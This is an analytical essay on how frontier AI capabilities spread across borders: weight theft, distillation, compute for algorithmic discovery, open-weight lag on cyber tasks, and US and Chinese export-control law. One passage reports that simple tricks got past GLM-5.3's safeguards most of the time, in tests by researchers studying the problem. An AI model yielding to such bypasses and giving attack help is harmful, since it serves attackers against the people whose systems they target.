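A researcher who joins a foreign company brings knowledge that papers usually leave out, such as which promising variants failed. Departing staff remember this even if their employer forbids them to take files. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) writes that the people able to advance frontier AI plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so a few moves abroad can matter.

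A finished model's files are small enough for thieves to copy quickly. Kimi K3's weights, at 1.56 terabytes, would take about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take about two weeks, giving security staff time to notice. Security has an advantage over the other measures in the table because it withholds nothing from the intended readers or customers.

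Distilling a hosted model requires only a customer account. The distiller collects many of the model's answers and trains a new model to assign a high probability to each token in them. The new model learns to behave like the hosted model on questions similar to those the distiller asked, but the distiller does not obtain the hosted model's weights or training method.

Suppose a distiller wants 10 million answers and each account may request 2,000 a day. With 100 accounts, this takes 50 days. If the developer detects and closes each account after five days, the distiller needs 1,000 accounts. Closing accounts therefore makes copying more expensive but does not prevent it. Stricter limits would also inconvenience honest customers who use the model heavily.

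Distillation also copies some abilities better than others. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap, possibly because a model can't learn from answers its teacher refuses to give. If so, filters on a hosted model protect against copying as well as direct misuse.

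If a foreign laboratory can obtain an ability through several channels, closing one delays the laboratory only until the next fastest succeeds. Suppose the laboratory could download the ability in 5 months, distil it in 6 or rediscover it in 9. Withholding the weights would cause a delay of one month, and stopping distillation as well would bring the total to four. With both channels closed, the delay depends on how hard the ability is to rediscover.

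### How little equipment a discovery needs

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. To assess what it had taken to discover each one, he estimated from the original paper the total number of calculations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

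About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight Nvidia H100s, a leading data-centre chip of the time. A similar chip cost about $32,000 in early 2025, so eight would have cost roughly a quarter of a million dollars, which a university department or a small company could afford. About half would also have been possible under a limit on total calculations equal to the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

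The most famous item on the list is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Barnett estimates that their experiments took 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations on one machine with eight older chips. One H100 at its full rated speed could repeat all the experiments in about 11 hours.

A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any computation, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. But some of these required a lot of hardware. Researchers tested one method of dividing a model among many chips on the equivalent of about 480 H100s. That requirement does little to protect a leading country, since a laboratory without hundreds of chips has little use for the method.

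Barnett concluded that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better methods. He drew the same conclusion about American export controls on chips, because rival states probably already have enough hardware for the research.

His figures leave out failed or unpublished experiments, as well as later work to confirm that a method holds up in larger models. He also had no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations, including several that needed the most computation. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully and look for methods that need less testing.

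Discovery also requires increasing amounts of computation. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the requirement grew about two and a half times a year. The most demanding was a method for training a model to predict several tokens at once, whose experiments would have occupied eight H100s for about 18 months at full speed. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will require about 1,000 H100s. A limit on computing power that would have stopped little research in 2020 could therefore stop much more in 2028.

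### Why the payoff needs many chips

Counting innovations gives minor and major ones equal weight. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead examined how much each one had contributed. They started from an earlier estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods had cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000.

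In one study, researchers removed modern improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computation. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, made a small model only 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

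Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of calculation. To see why this can happen, suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error is *A* × *C*<sup>−*a*</sup> with the old design and *B* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup> with the new one, where *C* is the number of calculations. When the old design uses *C* calculations, the new one can match it with fewer, by a factor of

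(*A*/*B*)<sup>1/*b*</sup> × *C*<sup>1 − *a*/*b*</sup>.

The advantage is the same at every size if *a* and *b* are equal, and grows with *C* if *b* is larger. For example, if 1 − *a*/*b* is 0.25, a laboratory with 10,000 times as much computing power gets ten times the advantage from the same idea.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their measurements to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, the amount that the trend among notable models implies for 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else they included contributes a factor of 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared using logarithms. By that measure, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of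 the gain.

The estimate is a long extrapolation from small models. The largest Transformer in the study had 29 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of a frontier model, and a slight error in the exponents would change the result considerably. The study did not test better training data, and it stopped at 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on training models to reason. The estimate leaves a factor of 6.5 of the original 22,000 unexplained.

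The two studies seem to disagree about chips. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on computing power could substantially slow progress in methods, partly because an idea that only pays off at large scale may look mediocre in a small test. The Transformer, which appears in both studies, largely reconciles them. It accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, and exploiting it fully takes enormous computing power, but by Barnett's count it was among the innovations that needed the least to discover.

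Publication removes much of the remaining difficulty of discovery. According to Scher, people in the industry report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones. Finding out which ones work at scale is expensive, and a laboratory that publishes a method it has already used in a frontier model spares readers that expense. They still need their own chips to benefit from the method.

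A government can control chips more easily than ideas. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a chip can be in only one data centre at a time. An idea can be shared without its owner losing it, and eight chips are enough to develop many ideas further. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small, which could make an agreement to restrict research hard to enforce.

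Chip controls still don't stop a capable laboratory. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek reported training it in 2.8 million chip-hours on a weaker chip than the H100, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on H100s for a Llama model that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. The controls evidently did hurt the company, since its chief executive said that bans on shipments of advanced chips were its problem and that money never had been. But they may also have given DeepSeek a reason to find methods that need fewer chips, and it then published those methods.

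### How long a lead lasts

A country without its own frontier laboratory has to wait for as long as the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and also let them attack simulated company networks.

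The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. On the short tasks, it did about as well as a Claude model four months older, and in the networks it got about as far as one almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It also warned that the results did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump that two closed models had made that spring.

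In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model matched a closed model from June and that open-weight models' lag behind closed ones had "broadly held". According to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026), Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That is too few attempts to say that either is better. Neither model got through the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had. A successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would do against a well-protected company.

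Other researchers have measured the lag differently. The research group Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, uses a similar index for hacking alone. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first public closed model to reach an open-weight model's score on a general index.

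| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

(The December figure for AISI is the time between the release of Mythos 5 in June and the posting of Kimi's weights in November.)

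The lag changes from day to day. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot posted its weights and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open-weight model had appeared. All these figures count from the public release of a closed model. Laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead over what foreigners can download is longer. But Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, so the lag does not show how far China is behind the United States.

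A lead of a few months is useful if defenders are ready to use it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that Anthropic's selected partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which also builds complete attacks on its own. In the researchers' tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards on recent open-weight models were little obstacle.

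### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's experience with Llama shows how little a developer can do once its weights are abroad. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters article from November 2024, describes a paper by six Chinese researchers. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. They further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 100,000 records of military dialogue to create ChatBIT, a model for gathering intelligence and informing operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command.

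Meta's terms forbade military use, espionage and weapons development. They gave Meta grounds to object, and probably deterred companies that have lawyers and do business with Meta. The terms also required any service with more than 700 million users to ask for a licence, which is easy to apply because such services are few and well known. But Meta could not monitor the copies, and the public learned about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper. Nor could Meta recall the copies, and it could hardly expect to win a lawsuit against China's army.

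Meta called the army's use "unauthorized" and played down its importance. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens in a normal training run. This comparison somewhat misses the point, since Meta had already done the part of the training that needed trillions of tokens and the researchers did not have to repeat it.

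In Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a longer version of the Reuters story, a Meta spokesperson argued that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. This is a better defence. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT beat some other models, but they did not explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone was using the model. Reuters could not confirm its abilities. The licence failed to prevent military work, but the case does not prove that Llama gave the Chinese military anything important.

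A few days later, Meta opened Llama to the American military. Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US agencies and contractors working on national security could use the models. Deccan Herald described this as an exception to Meta's ban on military use and named Lockheed Martin and Palantir among the companies involved. Meta also told Mobile World Live that it was extending access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. From then on, Meta's terms prohibited military use only by countries outside this group. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, cited uses by both countries as a challenge to existing governance of the technology.

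According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the American government debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. By then a ban would have done little to prevent projects like ChatBIT, since the best open-weight models were Chinese. A military institute in Beijing that wanted to repeat the project could start with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no American licence would apply.

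### What comes back, and what a closed country loses

Ideas also travel from China to the United States. Llama 3 tracks word order using rotary position embedding, which rotates the numbers representing each word by an angle that depends on the word's position in the text. Researchers at a Chinese company published the method in 2021, after experiments on hardware about as fast as a single H100. American researchers later adjusted it so that models could handle longer texts.

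Barnett's list suggests that in 2024 more methods were still flowing into China than out of it. Of the 17 innovations he found in DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from outside the company and 11 from outside China. Of the 24 he found in Llama 3, only rotary embedding came from China. He thinks the list probably overstates China's share, because developers tend to cite their own colleagues. But the list covers only two models, and Chinese laboratories have since become the leading publishers of open weights.

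Countries can exchange methods quickly. In April 2024, researchers in the United States and France published their work on predicting several tokens at once. By December, DeepSeek had tested its own version and used it in V3. Americans could then read how DeepSeek had done it.

A country that closes itself off loses its part in this exchange. Suppose laboratories in two countries publish 100 useful methods a year, 60 from the leader and 40 from the follower, and everyone can use all of them. If both countries stop sharing, the leader has 60 new methods a year and the follower has 40. The leader gains an advantage over the follower but gets 40% fewer methods each year than before. Rediscovery would shrink both the loss and the advantage. Whether ending the exchange is worthwhile for the leader depends on whether it cares more about being ahead or about how much it can do.

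A leading country that stops publishing can keep reading other countries' research only while they continue to publish, and they have less reason to do so when they get nothing back. Its own laboratories also cannot publish for one another without publishing for foreigners, so secrecy towards China would deprive a university in California of methods developed a few miles away.

Keeping foreign researchers out also harms a country, since they bring knowledge as well as taking it away. William Hannas of Georgetown University told Reuters that the best Chinese and American AI scientists work together too much for China to be excluded. A government could break up those collaborations, but its own scientists would lose their partners too.

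A country that gave up open weights would also lose the privacy, control and outside safety research that they make possible. Its users could download foreign models instead, but would depend on whatever safeguards their developers included.

Hedlin argues that an American withdrawal would also make the world less safe, because other countries would adopt Chinese open-weight models. Closed American models could not fully replace these, since many users want cheap models they can modify and run themselves. He points out that the United States has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, which would help it develop better safeguards and spread them through its own open releases. He compares this to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

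The argument is convincing for ordinary users, who would benefit from a safer model if it were as good and as cheap as the alternatives, but much less so for attackers, who can choose the least protected model from any country. Hedlin's point about diplomacy may be more important. If the United States had no frontier open-weight models of its own, China could dismiss an American proposal to regulate them as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry.

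## How export law treats models, methods and published research

A government that wants to keep a model or method from foreigners usually uses export control, which requires people to get its permission before they send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreigners. Knowledge can travel in emails, lectures and conversations, so officials have to decide what counts as exporting it. In 2026 the United States applied export control to two AI models, and China proposed to apply it to many more. The two governments disagreed about whether a foreigner who only uses a model over the internet has received an export.

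### Licences for knowledge

The US Commerce Department controls dual-use exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled goods, software and "technology", a term that covers information needed to develop, produce or use something. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The bureau can grant a licence, with or without conditions, or refuse it.

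The bureau's rules also cover knowledge shared within the United States. If an engineer in California explains a controlled design to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Showing the colleague a drawing or handing over a file also counts. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt. The rule has a sensible purpose, since people can take what they know home with them, but it is awkward for AI laboratories, which hire from all over the world.

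The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by writing to it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these "is-informed" letters are fairly common in the chip trade, where they require an American exporter to get a licence to deal with a particular customer. The government does not publish the letters, and often follows them with a broader public rule. They let officials act within days, but nobody outside the company can easily check the officials' reasons.

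### How publishing lifts a control

American export law does not apply to published information. Unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Sending a manuscript to a journal also counts if the author intends the work to become public.

Export controls restrict a developer who shares a controlled method with a few people, but not one who publishes it. Suppose the government put near-miss training, the invented method for cheaper training runs, on its control list. The laboratory would then need a licence to email the method to one engineer in Shanghai, but it could post the same document on arXiv without one, where every engineer in Shanghai could read it. After posting it, the laboratory could also send the email without a licence.

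This odd result makes sense for two reasons. A licence requirement for something that anyone can download would burden honest people without stopping anyone, and scientists need to know that they can publish without asking an official. A related exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, if they have accepted no restrictions on doing so. This is partly why American universities often refuse secrecy clauses from sponsors.

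The exclusion for published research makes some compromises between secrecy and publication harder. If a team publishes a result but withholds the dangerous details, export control can still apply to those details. Showing them to a trusted reviewer in another country may require a licence if the technology is on the control list. A system of tiered disclosure with foreign members would need the government's cooperation, or at least a standing exception.

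Commerce followed the same principle when it first tried to control weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences for the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it exempted published weights, so a developer could have avoided the requirement by publishing them. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

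Officials can narrow the exclusion by regulation, and have done so before. Some published encryption software remains controlled until its author notifies the government. Since 2020 the rules have also covered certain files for making gun parts, even when someone posts them on a public website. The bureau could write a similar exception for model weights, but courts might find it unconstitutional.

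### Encryption code as speech

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish a paper describing Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised, along with its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. American law then classed strong encryption as a munition, and the department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995.

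A federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In 1999 a panel of the appeals court for the western states upheld the result in *Bernstein v. United States* by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. They objected to the licensing system because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm time limit on the process and allowed no court review of the outcome. They did not rule out all government control of encryption. The dissenting judge thought that source code is mainly a tool for making a computer do something, and that controlling its export is therefore like controlling the export of a device.

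*Bernstein* did not settle whether code is speech, although people often cite it as if it did. The appeals court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules to let people post encryption source code if they notified it first. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A third agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed. Under these decisions, code has some protection, but the government has some room to regulate its effects.

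The encryption rules also failed in practice. They treated printed code more leniently than the same code on a disk, so the engineer Philip Karn could export a cryptography textbook but not a disk of the programs printed in it. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages to rebuild the program. By the late 1990s foreign companies were selling strong encryption anyway, and American firms complained that the rules mainly drove away their customers.

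Opponents of controls on AI cite the encryption precedent, and it is a good reason for caution about trying to control something that fits in a book. It is less useful for judging danger, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and its spread made banking and private messages safer. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers could do much more harm relative to its benefits, so the fact that controlling encryption was a mistake does not show that controlling such a model would be.

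### Whether weights are speech

The courts have not settled whether this protection extends to model weights. Vagle (2026) calls the answer unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

Researchers who think weights are speech can point out that they publish weights to communicate a result. If a paper claims that a training method works, readers can use the weights to test the claim. Developers also make many deliberate choices about how a model should write and what it should refuse, and the weights convey those choices to the model's users.

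An argument against giving weights the same legal protection as source code is that nobody can read them. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes. Printed with two characters for each byte and 3,000 characters a page, they would fill about a billion pages, and an expert who read them all would learn almost nothing. The panel in *Bernstein* relied on the fact that people read source code, and it expressly left open whether the same protection covers code that only machines can read. Weights are closer to machine-readable code, because an automatic process produces them and most people download them to use the model rather than to find out what its makers think.

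The argument against protection seems much stronger for a bare file of weights than for the paper and training code that go with it. If courts agree, a government could restrict the weights of a dangerous model but would struggle to restrict the method. That would be a problem for anyone worried about rivals, because rivals may gain more in the long run from the method than from the weights.

Even if weights are speech, the government could still regulate them under the approach in *Corley* if it showed that the rule serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. A requirement to get permission before release is harder to defend, because American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance. In 1979 a judge did temporarily forbid *The Progressive* to print its article on the hydrogen bomb, but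 the government dropped the case after others published similar material.

Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Based on the *Bernstein* opinion, these could be clear criteria for refusal, a fixed deadline and quick review by a court. Vagle's advice is sensible because developers deserve such protections anyway and the system would survive a later ruling that weights are speech. The deadline would be the hardest part, since evaluators may need weeks to test a new kind of model.

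### The June 2026 order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government was concerned that users could get around the safeguards on the models' cyber abilities. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

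Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls to regulate a specific frontier model on national security grounds.

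A website can guess a visitor's location from their internet address, but not their nationality. A block on foreign addresses would shut out an American on holiday in Paris and admit a French student in Boston. Checking passports would work better, though not perfectly. Suppose a service has 10 million users, including 4 million foreigners, and its check is right 99% of the time. It would wrongly block 60,000 Americans and admit 40,000 foreigners, and each wrongful admission could violate the order.

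Many users also reach a model through somebody else's software. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that a sales platform or coding tool might send requests to Fable automatically, including requests from a foreign employee who did not know which model was answering. Anthropic could see the company's account but not necessarily who was using it. To comply fully, every business in the chain would have had to record its employees' nationalities and pass that information on.

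On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5. So Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first, which makes sense if officials trusted the selected users more than the safeguards.

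The order was in effect for 18 days before the Commerce Department withdrew it on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards and would restore access the next day.

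The order affected at least one other developer. On the day of the second letter, another company announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. It described this as a short-term step. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary process for such cooperation, but a company that has seen the government shut down a competitor's product may not feel entirely free to refuse a request.

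### Whether using a hosted model is an export

According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two legal powers. A section of the 2018 act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

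The main difficulty is that a customer of a hosted model never receives the model, because only questions and answers cross the border. The bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives neither the technology nor the source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since, and the bureau still had them on its website when it sent the letter.

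Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the bureau power over remote access to controlled items. This supports the objection only modestly. The bill would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power, but legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a disputed power.

It is also unclear why the model counts as controlled "technology". Under the act, technology is information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter did not identify what that was. The AI Diffusion Rule had at least specified the weights. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, so it is a strange basis for a rule that also covered civilians elsewhere, such as a nurse in Norway.

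The government's position still has a practical logic. If a model can find and exploit software flaws, a hostile intelligence service benefits from using it even without the weights, and a control on weights alone would not stop the service from paying for access. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence a factual basis. It also suggests a narrower reading of the letter, in which officials wanted to control dangerous outputs and did not claim authority over AI models in general. On that reading, an answer containing controlled technical information could be an export, as an engineer's email could be, but help with a cover letter would not be.

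That rule would be more defensible than a complete shutdown but harder to enforce, since someone would have to classify the answers. The objections show that existing law fits hosted models badly, but they are not reasons to deny governments any power over these models. A new statute could grant that power with clearer limits.

The secrecy of the process was a separate problem. Just Security noted that when Anthropic announced the order, the government had not published it, its reasons or its legal basis. Because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, observers wondered whether officials had singled the company out. If other models had the same weakness, as Anthropic maintained, an order against one company left most of the danger in place. Public guidance on the threat and how to remove it would have helped everyone judge the order and helped other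 developers see what to fix.

A customer that had used Fable 5 and employed people in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. The withdrawal gave the customer most of what it wanted, so a court is less likely to rule on the central question. The next company to receive such a letter may therefore face the same uncertainty.

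The order showed customers abroad that Washington could cut them off overnight from a service they depended on, for reasons that had nothing to do with them. Nobody can cut off a model that a customer has already downloaded, so the episode strengthened the case for open weights in other countries. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) raises the related question of what a ban on open-weight models would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the digital services it relies on. China's commerce ministry later defended its own proposed controls by noting that all the major economies had adopted export controls of some kind.

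### China's October 2026 proposal

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or requires a licence for, and has revised it several times since 2001. On October 16, 2026, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. Their Announcement No. 48, carried by the news agency Xinhua, lists 23 AI technologies related to large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026)).

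China's draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. The prohibited AI items include large models trained on what China classes as core national data, and high-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work, according to *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术*, a report by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists some methods of designing AI chips among the prohibited items.

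The draft would also ban the export of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, but only restrict technology that helps people find software flaws. The distinction is reasonable in principle, since defenders need to find flaws too. It will be harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because one that is good at finding flaws is often good at exploiting them.

The business magazine Caixin (财新网) reported in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) that China's export restrictions would cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters. The main text of the announcement does not give this figure and leaves the exact scope to an annex. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said in an interview published by 凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), that most of the listed technologies have specific technical limits.

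A limit on model size is easy to check, but size is a poor measure of danger. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be above the reported limit, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B would need about 74 times as many parameters to reach it. A developer could stay just below the limit and train the model for longer, or distil a large model into a smaller one. The Diffusion Rule's limit on training computation had a similar weakness, because better methods can produce the same ability with less computation.

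DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) described the draft as targeting top-ranked models. A model's rank tracks its ability more closely than its size does but, as with DeepSeek's tiers, a model can fall in rank without becoming less dangerous. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. This suits a government that wants to protect its industry's lead much better than one that wants to prevent misuse.

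Under the ministry's test, restricted technology is exported when it moves from inside China to outside it. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports how the spokesperson applied this test to the ways Chinese companies sell AI abroad. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers in another country counts as an export, but letting foreigners use the same model through a programming interface, an app or a website does not, nor does putting a lightweight version on a device.

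Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would stay outside the catalogue. Future open-source releases of restricted AI technology would need a licence, but it would be granted automatically. The ministry said this would in practice let companies export as soon as they report. The same treatment would apply to Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad and to joint research that uses foreign resources. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get further help with the technology exports their cooperation requires.

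Even with an automatic licence, the company has to tell the government what it is about to release, and officials could later make approval less automatic without a new law. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was using the proposal as a whole to make clear that it could stop the flow of open models, but was not stopping it.

One part of the plan, a registration requirement, took effect at once. From October 16, anyone exporting a listed technology had to register beforehand, and exports already under way had to be registered too. The requirement applies when an owner transfers technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the commerce ministry can add other cases. Exporters must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. The ministry said it wanted to gauge demand for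 such exports and guard against risks.

By October 22 DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and cited in ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The public consultation closed on November 15, and registration remains compulsory until the revised catalogue takes effect. So far registration has given Beijing more information about open releases but has not visibly reduced them.

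Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, suggests that this tolerance comes from the benefits of open models. They showed that China was not as far behind as many had thought, and they brought Chinese companies attention, investors and users around the world. They also suited companies that had too few chips to serve every customer themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the state already watches China's internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change it. The government could stop the releases, so it must have considered the risks of models like K3 acceptable.

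Beijing's view may already be changing. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Chinese officials had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. The October draft would give officials a legal tool for dealing with the weights, though it does not restrict hosted access.

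### Two ideas of what crosses the border

| What happens | US law and the June order | China's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner abroad uses a hosted model | An export, under the June order | Not an export |
| A developer installs a covered model's weights on a server abroad | An export | An export, with an automatic licence in lower-risk cases such as the developer's own cloud |
| A developer posts new weights for anyone to download | No control once they are public | An automatic licence |
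| Someone sends a foreigner a published paper | No control | No control |
| A foreign employee at home learns a controlled method | An export | Not among the cases listed for registration |

In June the United States treated the use of a model as the export, while China's draft concerns possession of the technology. Each approach partly suits the country's own companies. Leading American developers keep their weights and sell access, so access is what foreigners can get from them. Chinese developers want foreign customers for their hosted services, which the draft does not restrict.

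Rules on use and rules on possession also guard against different dangers. A rule on use can stop an attacker from renting a capable model, but it requires checking or excluding millions of harmless customers. A rule on possession does not stop that attacker, but it keeps a foreign company from obtaining the weights of an unpublished model. The company could still copy some of the model's abilities by distillation, training its own model on answers from a hosted service that the rule exempts.

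Despite these differences, neither government claimed control over what was already public.

### What a ban on open weights could reach

In 2026 the American government considered and rejected a ban on open-weight models. Such a ban could have taken several forms, with very different effects. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask what it would look like and whether anyone could carry it out.

Congress or the bureau could require American developers to get a licence before posting weights. This version is the easiest to enforce, because only a few companies can train a frontier model and the government knows where they are. It would have to overcome the First Amendment objections, and it would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, it would immediately remove some of their competitors.

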